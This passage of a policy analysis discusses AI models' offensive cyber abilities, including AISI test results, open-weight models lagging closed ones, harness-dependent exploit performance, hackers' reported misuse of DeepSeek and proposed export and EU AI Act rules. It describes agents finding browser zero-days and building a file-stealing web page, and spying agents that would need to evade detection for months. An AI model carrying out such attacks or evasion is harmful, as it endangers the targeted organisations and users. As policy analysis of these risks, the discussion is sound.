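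The first assumption now looks too cautious. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that when the Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber ability would slow down. The second assumption looks too generous, because the tests have exact goals and hardly any defenders, while an AI agent used for spying would have to stay hidden for months and recognise what was worth stealing. If models keep improving at long attacks but not at evasion, as GPT-6 Astra did, agents could reach a horizon of 480 hours and still fail at the campaigns that Ee and colleagues have in mind.

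### Whether restricting models delays attackers

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, which is the main argument for restricting the strongest models. If attackers get Mythos-level ability six months after defenders, defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws.

The delay helps some defenders more than others. Once a patch exists, six months is plenty of time for companies that update their Windows computers promptly. But open-source maintainers had not yet patched most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, and owners of old routers may never install a patch.

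Others think the time for restrictions has passed. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* says open-weight models already speed up experts' work, though it accepts that attackers can't simply ask one to run a whole campaign. Lawfare reads a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. Evidence of misuse is growing. CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

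It is less clear how much harm the spread of these models has done. In the autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible damage. After many serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it.

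Lambert's argument depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos, but Barry's estimate suggests it isn't. If Barry counts from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. A quiet month with GLM-5.3 would then be weak evidence of what would happen with an open-weight Mythos. Lambert's point that an exploit is only one step in an attack is stronger. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get the right people to visit it.

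Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting one model is necessary but not sufficient, because offensive ability comes from the model and its harness together. They cite a test of 89 command-line tasks in which the same model solved between 20% and 80% of the tasks, depending on the harness. The search that found ten browser zero-days with an open-weight model also supports their argument.

A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. The security firm A Security ran seven models in its own harness and had them investigate the same 100 leads on web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed finding. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% per run, and the other closed models did no better. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most expensive,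 at $31.85 per finding.

The difference in skill may be tiny, since 93% and 86% correspond to 13 and 12 of the 14 flaws in each test environment. The costs exclude the search for leads and other parts of the system, and A Security didn't test any of Anthropic's models. Still, once a harness supplies good leads, a cheap open-weight model seems to do this kind of work about as well as an expensive closed one.

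But someone has to build that harness. The tiny model in Riegler and colleagues' system triggered no flaws without the system's hand-written parts, while Mythos Preview needed only a short prompt. Restricting the strongest models therefore probably hinders people who can't build a good harness more than it hinders intelligence agencies and expert criminals. That would still be worthwhile, since there are many more people in the first group.

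The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. China's government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and may restrict overseas use of models it considers world-leading. If these policies last, the lag could grow again. But they can't remove the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, and better harnesses may continue to improve those models' performance.

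Riegler and colleagues think whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do, often the builder of the harness, should have to assess its offensive ability. They argue that none of the roles to which the EU's AI Act assigns duties (provider, deployer, distributor and importer) clearly fits someone who builds a harness around another company's model. A new duty could work for security firms and AI developers, which are identifiable businesses with customers, but it would do little about a criminal who privately builds a harness around a downloaded model.
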